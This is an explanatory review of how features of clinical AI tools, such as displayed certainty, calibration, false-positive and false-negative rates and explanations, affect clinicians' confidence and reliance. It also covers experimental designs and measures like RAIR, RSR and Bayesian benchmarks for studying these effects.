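# How features of AI models affect clinicians' confidence: the evidence and the methods

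## The question and what confidence means here

Many parts of medicine now use clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians make decisions. A program may mark a suspected tumour on a chest X-ray, estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate, or suggest a diagnosis from a written history. A doctor, nurse or other professional then decides what to do. Many of the newer programs use artificial intelligence (AI) models that learn patterns from large numbers of past cases.

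How much weight a clinician gives to an AI system's advice depends partly on the clinician's experience and the patient. It may also depend on whether the system shows a percentage beside its answer, how often it has been right, what kind of mistake it makes, and how it explains and words its output. Manufacturers can change many of these features, so it matters whether the features affect what clinicians believe, and whether the effect is for the better.

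### A request for research in 2022

The English health service examined this question in a May 2022 report, *Understanding healthcare workers' confidence in AI* (Nix, Onisiforou and Painter, 2022). Nix, Onisiforou and Painter worked for Health Education England, then the body responsible for training NHS staff, and for the NHS AI Lab. They reviewed the academic literature and held semi-structured interviews with people including hospital doctors, GPs, company staff, regulators and academics. Forty of the interviewees agreed to be named.

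Their main recommendation was education for staff at every career stage. Among the further efforts they listed was research into how "certain AI model features influence confidence". They discussed five such features:

- Uncertainty quantification is any indication of how sure the system is of an output, such as a score, a scale, a phrase or a raw probability. In their example, one user sees a diagnosis of pneumonia with the words "high probability" and another sees it with "low probability".
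- Outlier detection compares a new patient with the cases in the training data and warns the user when the difference is large. Their example is a lung tumour detector that meets an X-ray of a patient who has had a lobe of the lung removed. The training data contained no such X-rays, and the tool alerts the user to treat its result as less reliable than normal.
- The scope of input data is the information that the model took into account. Suppose a skin cancer tool returns "benign" for a patient with strong risk factors. A GP who does not know whether the tool considered those factors may refer the patient anyway, while a GP who knows that it did may offer reassurance.
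- Explainability means some account of why the model produced its output. For images this is often a saliency map, which highlights the regions that weighed most in the prediction.
- Bias means systematically worse performance for some groups of patients. One widely used risk score took health costs as a stand-in for health needs, and so rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients.

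Little of this rested on experiments with clinicians. Nix and colleagues gave illustrations of outlier warnings and input scope but no studies of how users respond to them. They cited a user study of uncertainty displays, but it concerned non-expert users, and they asked for more research on how such displays affect clinical decisions. Their interviewees disagreed about whether a diagnosis with no probability attached would produce too much confidence or too little. Some wanted as much context as possible, while others preferred a tool that gives a decisive answer, or no answer when its uncertainty is too high.

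More had been written about explainability, but much of it consisted of technical tests and critical essays. One test suggested that some saliency methods highlight edges and textured areas regardless of what the model has learned. That is a good reason to doubt saliency maps, but it does not show how radiologists react to them. The cited studies on bias documented unequal performance, including a skin lesion classifier that was 17 per cent accurate in a sub-Saharan African population, but the worry about clinicians' confidence came from the interviews.

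Researchers had already run experiments on AI advice with clinicians by then. Nix and colleagues cited one from 2021 and interviewed two of its authors, but they used it mainly for how experts and non-experts differ. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) described the same imbalance in the wider field, where researchers had given much attention to bias in algorithms but less to bias among users or to what makes users rely on a tool.

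### Four things that "confidence" can mean

Nix and colleagues chose the word "confidence" with some care. They treated trust as typically a yes-or-no matter, and confidence as a matter of degree that can differ from one output of a system to the next. Even so, they used the one word for belief in a product, for belief in a single prediction, and for the workforce's belief in its own ability to use AI. Experiments need a finer division:

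- Confidence in the advice is how likely the clinician thinks it is that a particular output is correct.
- Decision confidence is how sure the clinician is of the final judgement, with or without AI.
- Trust is a general willingness to depend on the system. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.
- Reliance is what the clinician does with the advice, seen in whether the decision follows it.

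These can differ within a single case. For example, an emergency doctor might be treating a man with a cough and a fever who had part of a lung removed years ago. Her hospital has used a pneumonia detection tool for a year, and she would rate it highly on any questionnaire, so her trust is high. The tool's output for his X-ray is "pneumonia, high probability". She suspects that the training data contained few chests like his and thinks the output has about a 50 per cent chance of being correct, so her confidence in the advice is middling. She prescribes antibiotics anyway, because untreated pneumonia would be much worse than an unnecessary course of tablets. Her decision follows the advice, which counts as reliance. She is 95 per cent sure that treating him is right, so her decision confidence is very high.

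A researcher who saw only the prescription might conclude that she believed the tool, and one who saw only the questionnaire would expect her to believe it far more than she does. A radiologist who dislikes AI in general, by contrast, may be quite certain that a particular output is correct because he can see the same shadow himself.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from older research on automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed this research and set out a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and classed reliance as behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may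 trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. In their scheme, a clinician's confidence in one output is closer to a belief than to an attitude, which is another reason to measure it separately from trust.

### Calibration: when 80 per cent means 80 per cent

A displayed percentage helps a clinician only if it matches how often the system is right. Take 100 outputs to which a model attaches 80 per cent certainty. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. In general, for every level of certainty p:

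P(output is correct | stated certainty = p) = p

Nix and colleagues gave the example of an algorithm that estimates 80 per cent certainty but is right only 70 per cent of the time when tested. A clinician who takes the figure at face value expects 20 errors in every 100 such outputs and gets 30. They noted that such poor calibration is common in AI, particularly in deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind much image analysis. They wanted evidence of good calibration in a validation cohort, a separate group of patients used for testing, before anyone treated the percentages as a guide to confidence. The research they cited on people working with a miscalibrated model concerned non-expert users, who did not have enough knowledge beyond the model's to catch its errors, so it does not show whether experienced clinicians would do better.

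Calibration is an average, so a model that is well calibrated across all of a hospital's patients can still be poorly calibrated for a small group of them. It can also be highly certain and wrong, most easily when a patient differs from the training data, as in the example of the missing lobe. A well-calibrated model can also be uninformative. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have pneumonia, a program that displayed "10 per cent" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but would not help distinguish the patients who have pneumonia from those who don't.

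The number is also somewhat ambiguous. A 5 per cent probability of pneumonia is a fairly certain prediction that the patient does not have it, but a hurried reader could take "low probability" to mean that the system is unsure. Doctors can be miscalibrated in the same way as models, as when a doctor is 80 per cent sure of her diagnoses but right about 70 per cent of them.

### False alarms and misses

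The percentage of correct answers does not show whether the wrong ones are false positives or false negatives. A false positive is a finding of disease in a patient who does not have it, and a false negative is a failure to find disease in a patient who has it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative.

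Suppose a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia:

| | Pneumonia (100) | No pneumonia (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 90 correct | 180 false positives |
| Tool clears the patient | 10 false negatives | 720 correct |

Of the 270 flags, only 90, or one in three, are correct. Of the 730 all-clears, 720 are correct, or nearly 99 per cent. The tool's overall accuracy is 81 per cent, but a clinician who was 81 per cent confident in every output would trust the flags far too much and the all-clears too little. The right level of confidence also depends on how common pneumonia is among the patients. If only 10 of the 1,000 had pneumonia, the same tool would produce 207 flags, and 9 of them would be correct.

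These quantities are easy to mix up. Nix and colleagues wrote that the prostate-specific antigen test, a blood test for prostate cancer, has "a 75 per cent false positive rate". On the strict definition, the test would flag three quarters of men without cancer. They probably meant that three quarters of positive results are false.

The two errors may also affect confidence differently. Nix and colleagues described alert fatigue, in which clinicians who have seen too many false positives begin to ignore the alerts. Their interviewees also worried that staff under pressure may come to read the absence of a flag as a sign that a patient is at low risk, and so overlook a risk the tool missed.

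### Why higher confidence is not the aim

A clinician's confidence in a tool's advice helps the patient when the advice is right and harms the patient when it is wrong. Suppose clinicians and a tool disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients, and the tool is right about 60 of them and the clinicians about the other 40. If a new display persuades the clinicians to adopt the tool's answer in 10 more of these cases, regardless of whether it is correct, on average six patients gain a correct diagnosis and four lose one. If the tool were right about only 40 of the 100, on average four patients would gain a correct diagnosis and six would lose one. A display that raised confidence in correct outputs and lowered it in wrong ones would help with either tool.

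Nix and colleagues drew this as a chart, with the confidence that a case warrants on one axis and the clinician's actual confidence on the other. Ideally the two match, which puts the clinician on the diagonal. A clinician can reasonably trust a system and still have little confidence in one of its predictions, because it contradicts strong clinical evidence or because the patient is unusual. But a model may also pick up a correlation that human reasoning would miss, so a prediction that contradicts a doctor's intuition deserves a second look before she dismisses it. Nix and colleagues listed wasted resources and substandard care among the effects of too little confidence. Too much confidence lets errors through unchecked, which they called automation bias and other researchers call over-reliance. Rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

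The diagonal is much older than medical AI. Lee and See plotted trust against a machine's capability and used the term "calibrated trust" for a good match between the two. They credited the idea of calibration to Muir in 1987 and to Lee and Moray in 1994. Overtrust lies above the line and leads to misuse. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust lies below the line and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers.

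Lee and See added two conditions, resolution and specificity, which matter at least as much as the diagonal for clinical advice. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a tool is right 75 per cent of the time and a doctor is 75 per cent confident in every output, she sits on the diagonal on average but cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. A doctor whose trust is highly specific might believe a tool about pneumonia but doubt it about fractures, or believe it about most chests but doubt it about one with a missing lobe.

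Benda, Novak and colleagues (2021) argued in *Trust in AI* that this literature may hold important lessons for AI in healthcare. The framework applies well to healthcare, but it is less certain that the evidence does. A ship's crew learns of a navigation failure when the ship runs aground, but a doctor may never learn whether a patient she sent home had a tumour, so she has less information to correct her confidence.

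In the position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argued that evaluations built on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance at the AI's own task often fail to capture when a system is useful to clinicians. Their concern is reasonable, since a correct sepsis alert that the doctor fully believes doesn't help the patient if treatment began an hour earlier. A change in confidence therefore doesn't show benefit by itself. But confidence still matters when the advice arrives in time, because a doctor who misjudges the output may treat the wrong disease.

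## How the effect of a model feature is measured

To measure how a displayed percentage affects doctors' confidence, a researcher has to give doctors the same advice with and without the percentage and compare the results. Most experiments on model features follow a similar plan, but their findings depend heavily on which doctors see which version, where the advice comes from, and what the researcher counts as a change.

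### The usual experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a pneumonia tool should show how certain it is.

1. She collects X-rays with a reference diagnosis, which may come from later tests or from a panel of experts.
2. A clinician looks at an X-ray without any advice, decides whether the patient has pneumonia, and rates how sure he is.
3. The tool's answer appears. In some readings it is just "pneumonia", and in others it is "pneumonia, 92 per cent". Nothing else about the advice differs.
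4. The clinician decides again and rates his confidence again. He may also rate how likely it is that the tool's answer is correct. That gives his confidence in the advice, while the rating of his own answer gives his decision confidence.
5. The researcher compares the changes between the two versions.

Unless researchers record a clinician's answer before showing the AI's advice, they can see whether the clinician agreed with the tool but not whether he changed his mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Twenty asked for an answer before the advice and another after it. Four showed the advice from the start, including some that also used the before-and-after method. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people, so the review is a better guide to methods than to how clinicians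 respond.

Clinicians who are asked for an answer before they see the AI's advice may defend that answer afterwards. This order also differs from practice in many clinics, where the AI's mark is already on the image when the clinician opens it. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with health professionals and found one that compared giving the advice before and after the clinician's own assessment. In that study, clinicians performed better when the advice came first.

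The measured effect also depends on the rating scale. Some experiments use five or six steps from "not confident" to "very confident", and others a scale from 0 to 100. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with physicians and other clinicians, counted a rating of 50 or more on the 0–100 scale as a positive diagnosis. On such a scale, a move from 45 to 55 changes the diagnosis, but a move from 55 to 95 doesn't, although it is four times as large. If the scale runs from "certainly healthy" to "certainly ill", a rating of 5 also expresses high decision confidence, because the clinician is nearly sure that the patient is healthy.

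### A second look without AI

A doctor who reads the same image twice may feel more confident the second time, whatever the AI shows. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten radiology residents in Romania to read 112 mammography examinations. For each breast, the residents rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and chose a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that rises with suspicion of cancer and ran from 1 to 5 in this study. Four weeks later, they read the same images again with the output of a commercial AI system, and could also see their own first category and confidence score.

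The category changed in 9.7 per cent of 2,230 readings, and confidence changed in 19.2 per cent. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, and mean confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0 to 81.3 per cent, while exact agreement with a panel of two expert radiologists barely changed, from 46.6 to 47.6 per cent.

Nobody read the images a second time without AI, so Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of reading again, learning in the meantime, or holding on to the first answer. The residents' own reasons don't settle this, because no option specifically covered feeling surer after a second look. When only their confidence had changed, they chose "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason in 83 per cent of cases, but the only other options were that the AI had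 highlighted an overlooked finding and "other/unclear".

The AI probably had some influence on the categories. When it reported high suspicion, residents raised the category 63 times and lowered it 3 times, and when it found nothing, they raised it 12 times and lowered it 67 times. But residents can also correct mistakes just by taking a second look, and if the AI was usually right, those corrections would tend to move the categories in the same directions.

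Further groups of readers would separate these influences:

Effect of the AI = change with AI − change on a second reading without AI

Effect of the feature = change with AI and the feature − change with AI alone

Suppose mean confidence rises by 0.10 on a second reading without AI, by 0.21 with AI, and by 0.25 with AI that shows a percentage. The AI then accounts for 0.11 of the rise and the percentage for 0.04. To measure the effect of the percentage, a study needs a group that sees the AI's answer without it. The study does not need a group without AI, because the effect of reading twice is the same in both AI groups and cancels out. Cîrlig and colleagues had neither comparison group, so we cannot attribute their result to any feature of the system, or be certain that the system caused it.

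### Same clinicians or different ones

Researchers can show every clinician both versions of the advice (a within-person design) or randomly assign each clinician to one version (a between-person design).

Clinicians use rating scales very differently; one may rarely go below 4 out of 5, while another rarely goes above 3. In a between-person design, chance may put more of the generous raters in one group, and only a large sample makes this unlikely. A within-person design compares each clinician's ratings with their own, so consistent habits of rating high or low cancel out. If clinicians' average ratings under the two versions vary equally and have a correlation of r, a within-person study needs (1 − r)/2 times as many participants as a between-person study for the same precision, which is a quarter as many when r is 0.5.

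When each clinician uses both versions of a tool, one version can affect how they respond to the other. After 20 cases with percentages, a clinician may find a diagnosis of "pneumonia" without one suspicious, or may have learned that the tool's percentages are usually high. Randomising the order spreads this effect over both versions but does not remove it. Clinicians also shouldn't judge the same X-ray under both versions if they are likely to remember it. Researchers can avoid this by showing half the clinicians the percentage on only the odd-numbered cases and the other half on only the even-numbered ones.

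The better design depends on the feature. A percentage attached to a single output can be shown in some cases and left out of others, which suits a within-person design. Separate groups are usually safer for a feature such as a statement that the whole system is 85 per cent accurate, because doctors who have read it still know it when they judge later cases without it.

### Real AI and simulated AI

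Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 people in Sweden (181 GPs or GP trainees and 78 medical students). Each image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds. Participants chose between a normal eardrum, acute otitis media (an acute middle-ear infection) and otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection), and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Immediately afterwards they saw the same images in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis from a fictitious AI system. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, giving the highest to the correct diagnosis for 18 images and to a wrong one for the other three.

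Mean confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2, and accuracy rose from 64 to 75 per cent. Like the mammography study, this one had no second round without advice. Hedman and colleagues considered the effect of familiarity with the images negligible because accuracy did not drift over time, but people can feel more confident about a familiar image without being more accurate.

The AI was fictitious, so its probabilities did not come from a model with a track record on real patients. The experiment therefore cannot show how doctors respond to well-calibrated probabilities or to the errors of an actual product. It also doesn't isolate the effect of displayed certainty, because every participant saw the same probabilities with the same image, rather than some seeing a diagnosis at 60 per cent and others seeing it at 95 per cent.

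An advantage of simulation is that the researcher decides where the advice is wrong. She can give half the participants correct advice about an image and the other half incorrect advice about the same image, so that the image cannot explain a difference between the groups. Hedman and colleagues instead gave every participant wrong advice on the same three eardrum images, which were harder than the other 18. Before any advice, participants were right 41 per cent of the time on those three and 67 per cent of the time on the rest. Any difference between the effects of correct and incorrect advice in this study may therefore partly reflect how difficult the images were.

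A real system makes the errors that clinicians will meet in practice, including errors on unusual patients that an experimenter might not think to invent, but a good system makes few of them. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time would make about two errors in a set of 40 cases, too few to show how each clinician handles wrong advice. Researchers can add more cases that the tool got wrong, but this makes the tool less accurate in the experiment than the one on sale, and clinicians may notice. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI, as did 12 of the 45 in Jackson and colleagues'.

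### Allowing for both readers and cases

The 2,230 readings in the mammography study are not independent, because the same ten residents made all of them. A resident who tends to defer to computers will do so in many readings, and a mammogram with an ambiguous shadow may make all ten residents unsure.

The residents raised the category 125 times and lowered it 91 times, so 57.9 per cent of the changes were upward. If each change were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 51 to 64 per cent, enough to conclude that upward changes were more common. Cîrlig and colleagues allowed for repeated readings by the same resident and of the same breast, which widened the interval to 39.7 to 74.1 per cent, so the apparent tendency to upgrade could easily be due to chance. The evidence that confidence rose was stronger, with 86.7 per cent of confidence changes upward and an adjusted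 interval of 71.0 to 94.6 per cent. Even that interval may be somewhat too narrow, because such adjustments work best with many more than ten readers.

Another common approach is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the feature's effect together with the variation among clinicians and cases:

Confidence = baseline + effect of the feature + this clinician's tendency + this case's tendency + remaining error

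The analysis needs to account for differences between clinicians and between cases if the result is to apply beyond the experiment. If it accounts only for differences between clinicians, it may show that displaying a percentage changes confidence on these 20 X-rays, but not whether it would on another 20. A fuller statistical model also lets the feature's effect vary, because a percentage may reassure some doctors and irritate others.

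### Measures of confidence

The simplest measure is the difference between the two ratings:

Confidence change = final confidence − initial confidence

A positive number does not show an improvement. The researcher also needs to compare confidence with accuracy. Overconfidence is the gap between the two:

Overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. If mean confidence is 80 per cent and accuracy is 70 per cent, overconfidence is 10 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence. The subtraction only works if the ratings are probabilities, and a rating of 4 on a five-point scale doesn't mean 80 per cent. Many published experiments use such scales, so they can show that confidence changed but not how overconfident anyone was.

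Overconfidence can rise even when confidence does not change. On the three eardrum images with wrong advice, participants' mean confidence was 3.2 both before and after the advice, but their accuracy fell from 41 to 25 per cent. If a rating of 3.2 stands for the same probability both times, their overconfidence rose by about 16 points.

An average also doesn't show whether clinicians are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. This is Lee and See's concept of resolution, applied to single cases. So it is worth reporting confidence separately for correct and incorrect final answers, and for correct and incorrect advice.

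### Measures of reliance

The crudest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. It counts the many cases where the clinician would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction leaves these out:

Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the AI ÷ decisions that differed from the AI at first

If the answer is a number, such as a drug dose or a probability, researchers can measure how far the clinician moved. This is the weight of advice:

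Weight of advice = |final − initial| ÷ |advice − initial|

If a doctor first estimates a 30 per cent risk, sees the AI's estimate of 80 per cent and settles on 50 per cent, she has moved 20 points out of a possible 50, which gives a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when her first estimate matches the AI's. It also does not record the direction of movement, so it can misrepresent a doctor who moves away from the advice.

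None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two that do in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both use only cases in which, initially, either the clinician or the AI is right and the other is wrong, because cases without initial disagreement "do not clearly signal reliance on the system" (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the clinician switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the clinician is wrong at first and the AI is right

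Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the clinician keeps a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the clinician is right at first and the AI is wrong

If a clinician is wrong in 40 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 10 of them, her RAIR is 10/40, or 25 per cent. If she is right in 20 other cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps her answer in 17, her RSR is 17/20, or 85 per cent. Overall, she gains 10 correct diagnoses and loses 3, a net gain of 7.

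This clinician rejects most of the AI's bad advice, but also most of its good advice. Had she adopted the AI's answer every time, she would have gained 40 correct diagnoses and lost 20, a net gain of 20. Her caution leads to fewer correct diagnoses here because the AI is right in two thirds of the disagreements. If the numbers were reversed, with 20 cases where only the AI is right and 40 where only she is, the same RAIR and RSR would give 5 gains and 6 losses, and always adopting the AI's answer would give a net loss of 20. The two percentages describe her behaviour, but the researcher also needs the number of each kind of case to work out whether that behaviour helps patients.

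They also show whether she can tell good advice from bad. She switches in 25 per cent of the cases where the AI is right and 15 per cent of those where it is wrong (100 minus her RSR), so she can do this to some extent, but not well. A display that raised both rates by the same amount would make her follow the AI more often, but no better at telling when it is right.

Researchers have since used both measures with dermatologists. They can also be worked out for the eardrum study, because Hedman and colleagues published the number of decisions of each type:

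| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

RAIR is 51 per cent (784 out of 1,530), so participants who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice switched to the right answer about half the time. RSR is 46 per cent (148 out of 322), so those who started with a right answer and received wrong advice lost it 54 per cent of the time. On these figures, participants could hardly tell good advice from bad, perhaps partly because the images with wrong advice were harder. Their accuracy rose because the invented AI was right on about 18 of the 21 images. The counts imply a final accuracy of 70 per cent, but Hedman and colleagues report 75. The gap lies entirely in the rows with correct advice, so the true RAIR may be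 higher.

The 284 decisions in the third row are also odd, because the participant was right, the AI agreed, and the participant then changed to a wrong answer. If the count is accurate, participants changed their answers fairly often for reasons other than following the advice. A second round without AI would have measured these changes.

Published figures for over-reliance need careful reading because researchers define the term differently. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the "traditional view", which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. In the eardrum study, 585 of 777 decisions (75 per cent) would count as over-reliance by this definition, but in 411 of those the participant was already wrong before the advice appeared. Hedman and colleagues measured "automation bias", which here equals the number of right answers lost divided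 by the number kept when the advice was wrong. The result was 174/148, or 1.2. They wrote that the most experienced doctors, with a value of 0.9, "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". But a value of 0.9 means that these doctors lost about 47 per cent of their right answers, and their accuracy on the three images fell from 56 to 36 per cent.

### How far advice should move a belief

RAIR and RSR judge a clinician by whether the AI turned out to be right, which she could not know at the time. A different standard is the belief that a perfectly rational person would hold after seeing the advice. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, supplies it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

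Odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the AI gives a particular answer for patients with the disease as for patients without it. It equals sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity for a negative result.

Suppose a doctor has examined a patient and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia. Her odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity reports pneumonia. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, so her odds should rise to about 1.93, a probability of 66 per cent. If the tool reports no pneumonia, the ratio is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125, and her probability should fall to 5 per cent.

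Now swap the two figures:

| Tool | Belief before | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 80% | 30% | 66% | 5% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 30% | 77% | 9% |

Both tools are 85 per cent accurate in a group where half the patients are ill. A doctor who knows only that figure cannot tell whether, after a positive result, she should put the probability of illness at 66 or 77 per cent. An experiment that varies stated accuracy without giving the rate of each type of error therefore has no single right answer to judge participants against.

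Researchers can use the benchmark to calculate how much weight a clinician gave the advice from how far her belief changed. Suppose the doctor moves from 30 to 45 per cent after a positive result from the first tool, when the rule gives 66 per cent. On the log-odds scale, where multiplying odds becomes addition, she moved 0.65 units when she should have moved 1.50, so she gave the advice about 43 per cent of its proper weight. The researcher can then compare this percentage between versions of a display. The ordinary weight-of-advice measure is unsuitable here because it assumes that the doctor's final estimate should match the AI's answer.

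A displayed probability needs one more step, since it already takes account of how common the disease is. Suppose 30 per cent of the clinic's patients have pneumonia, the doctor's examination alone would lead her to estimate a 60 per cent probability, and a well-calibrated model, working from different information, displays 80 per cent. The examination multiplies the starting odds by 3.5 and the model multiplies them by about 9.3. Together they raise the odds from 0.43 to 14, a probability of 93 per cent. The combined estimate should be higher than either individual estimate, rather than an average such as 70 per cent, because two independent sources have each raised the probability of disease.

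### When the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the AI's errors are independent of the clinician's. Among patients with pneumonia, and separately among those without it, the AI must be no more likely to give a positive answer when the clinician suspects pneumonia than when she doesn't. This assumption is often false. For example, if both look at the same X-ray, an old scar that resembles an infection can fool both.

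A doctor sees the X-rays of 100 patients and puts each one's chance of pneumonia at 30 per cent, and 30 of them have it. If the tool keeps its usual sensitivity of 90 per cent and specificity of 80 per cent among these patients, it flags 27 of the ill and 14 of the healthy, so 66 per cent of the flagged patients (27 of 41) have pneumonia. But the scars and shadows that made the doctor suspicious may also mislead the tool. If they lower its specificity among these patients to 50 per cent, it still flags 27 of the ill, but it also flags 35 of the healthy. Only 44 per cent of the flagged patients (27 of 62) then have pneumonia, so a flag should raise the doctor's estimate from 30 to 44 per cent. By the simple benchmark, a doctor who made exactly this change would wrongly appear to have given the advice too little weight.

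*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a general rule for this adjustment. When the human's and the AI's evidence are equally precise and overlap by an amount λ, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap, each should receive the weight

1/(1 + λ)

on the logarithmic scale. Suppose that the starting odds are even and that the doctor's evidence and the AI's would each multiply them by 4, which alone would give 80 per cent. With no overlap, both count in full and the combined probability is 94 per cent. With an overlap of 0.5, each gets two thirds of its weight and the result is 86 per cent. With complete overlap each gets half, and the result is 80 per cent, because the AI has only repeated what the doctor already knew. Someone who neglects the overlap would go to 94 per cent in all three cases and be overconfident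 in the last two.

The paper treats neglect of the overlap and distrust of the AI as separate quantities, which can offset each other in an experiment. A doctor who discounts the AI out of suspicion but ignores the overlap may get close to the right answer by accident. Agarwal and colleagues tested radiologists against a Bayesian benchmark in 2023, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that they found both underweighting of the AI and neglect of the overlap. To measure the two separately, a researcher has to know how the tool performs among cases that gave clinicians a particular first impression, as well as its overall sensitivity and specificity. This requires a large set of cases with unaided readings by clinicians and outputs from the real system. A study that uses invented advice can't separate the two unless the researcher also invents the overlap and gives participants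 a fair way to learn it.

### How many studies there are

Jackson and colleagues searched for studies published between June 2013 and May 2025 in which health professionals used an AI system and researchers examined a factor that might affect the result. They kept 45 of the 5,850 articles. The counts below overlap because one study can examine several factors.

| Factor examined | Studies |
|---|---|
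| Clinician's expertise | 34 |
| Explanations of the AI's output | 19 |
| Whether the advice was correct | 13 |
| Clinician's attitudes beforehand | 11 |
| How certain the AI appeared | 2 |
| How the AI worded its advice | 2 |

The studies most often examined the clinician, and those that examined the system's features mostly looked at explanations. Only two examined displayed certainty, the first feature on Nix and colleagues' list. Jackson and colleagues counted 13 studies of correctness, but they included any study that analysed right and wrong advice separately. Such a study may have the same weakness as the eardrum experiment, where the wrong advice came with harder images.

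Thirty-three studies measured how well clinicians performed with the AI, 20 measured their attitudes and 18 measured their actions, such as agreeing or switching. Only five measured all three. If a study measures performance alone and finds that showing a percentage made no difference, readers cannot tell whether clinicians ignored the percentage or followed it to right and wrong answers equally often. Only eight of the 20 attitude studies measured confidence. Jackson and colleagues counted confidence in the AI and confidence in the AI-assisted decision together, so their count doesn't show how many studies measured each.

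The studies also covered a narrow range of settings. Twenty-nine used images or video, 36 concerned diagnosis, and only three used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Two studies took place in real clinics, one followed clinicians over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. Experience and feedback are the main ways a person could learn how much to trust a tool.

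There are more relevant experiments than these counts suggest. Jackson and colleagues left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, and that rule was a reason for excluding 222 articles at the last stage. The minimum makes sense for studying differences between clinicians, but reader studies in radiology often have few readers and many cases. The mammography study appeared too late to be included, and with ten residents it would have been too small anyway. Jackson and colleagues excluded another 209 articles because they had not examined any factor that might change how people worked with the AI, so many experiments test whether AI helps without testing which part of it helps.

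In September 2026, a review of remote consultations by Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, found even less evidence. It included six studies and rated the certainty of the evidence on clinicians' confidence as very low, the lowest grade on its scale. That evidence came from one controlled study, which measured trust. One reviewer did all the screening and registered the review only after completing it, so it may have missed relevant studies, but the rating is hard to dispute given what it found. Ba Srada and colleagues recommend that future trials measure confidence before and after clinicians see the AI's output, agreement with both correct and incorrect advice, and whether a clinician's confidence predicts accuracy.

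## Experiments on how certain the AI says it is

The most familiar form of displayed certainty is a percentage, but manufacturers can choose among several, and a clinician learns something different from each.

### Forms of displayed certainty

| Form | Example | What the clinician learns |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Pneumonia, 92 per cent" | The estimated chance that the output is correct |
| Category | "High certainty" | Whether that estimate is above a cut-off chosen by the manufacturer |
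| Shaded region | A coloured overlay on a scan | Which parts of the output are least reliable |
| Set of possible diagnoses | "Melanoma or benign mole" | Which diagnoses the model has not ruled out |
| Hedged phrase | "Pneumonia is likely" | A rough range of probability |
| Refusal to answer | "No result" | That the model's certainty was below a minimum |
| Warning of an unusual case | "This scan differs from the training data" | That the system's usual accuracy may not apply |

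The same hedged phrase can cover very different probabilities. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) labelled a probability scale for radiologists with phrases common in radiology reports. "Possible" covered 50 to 70 per cent, and "likely" 70 to 90 per cent. If an AI system used the same vocabulary, it would describe outputs at 71 per cent and at 89 per cent as "likely", although those at 71 per cent would be wrong more than twice as often.

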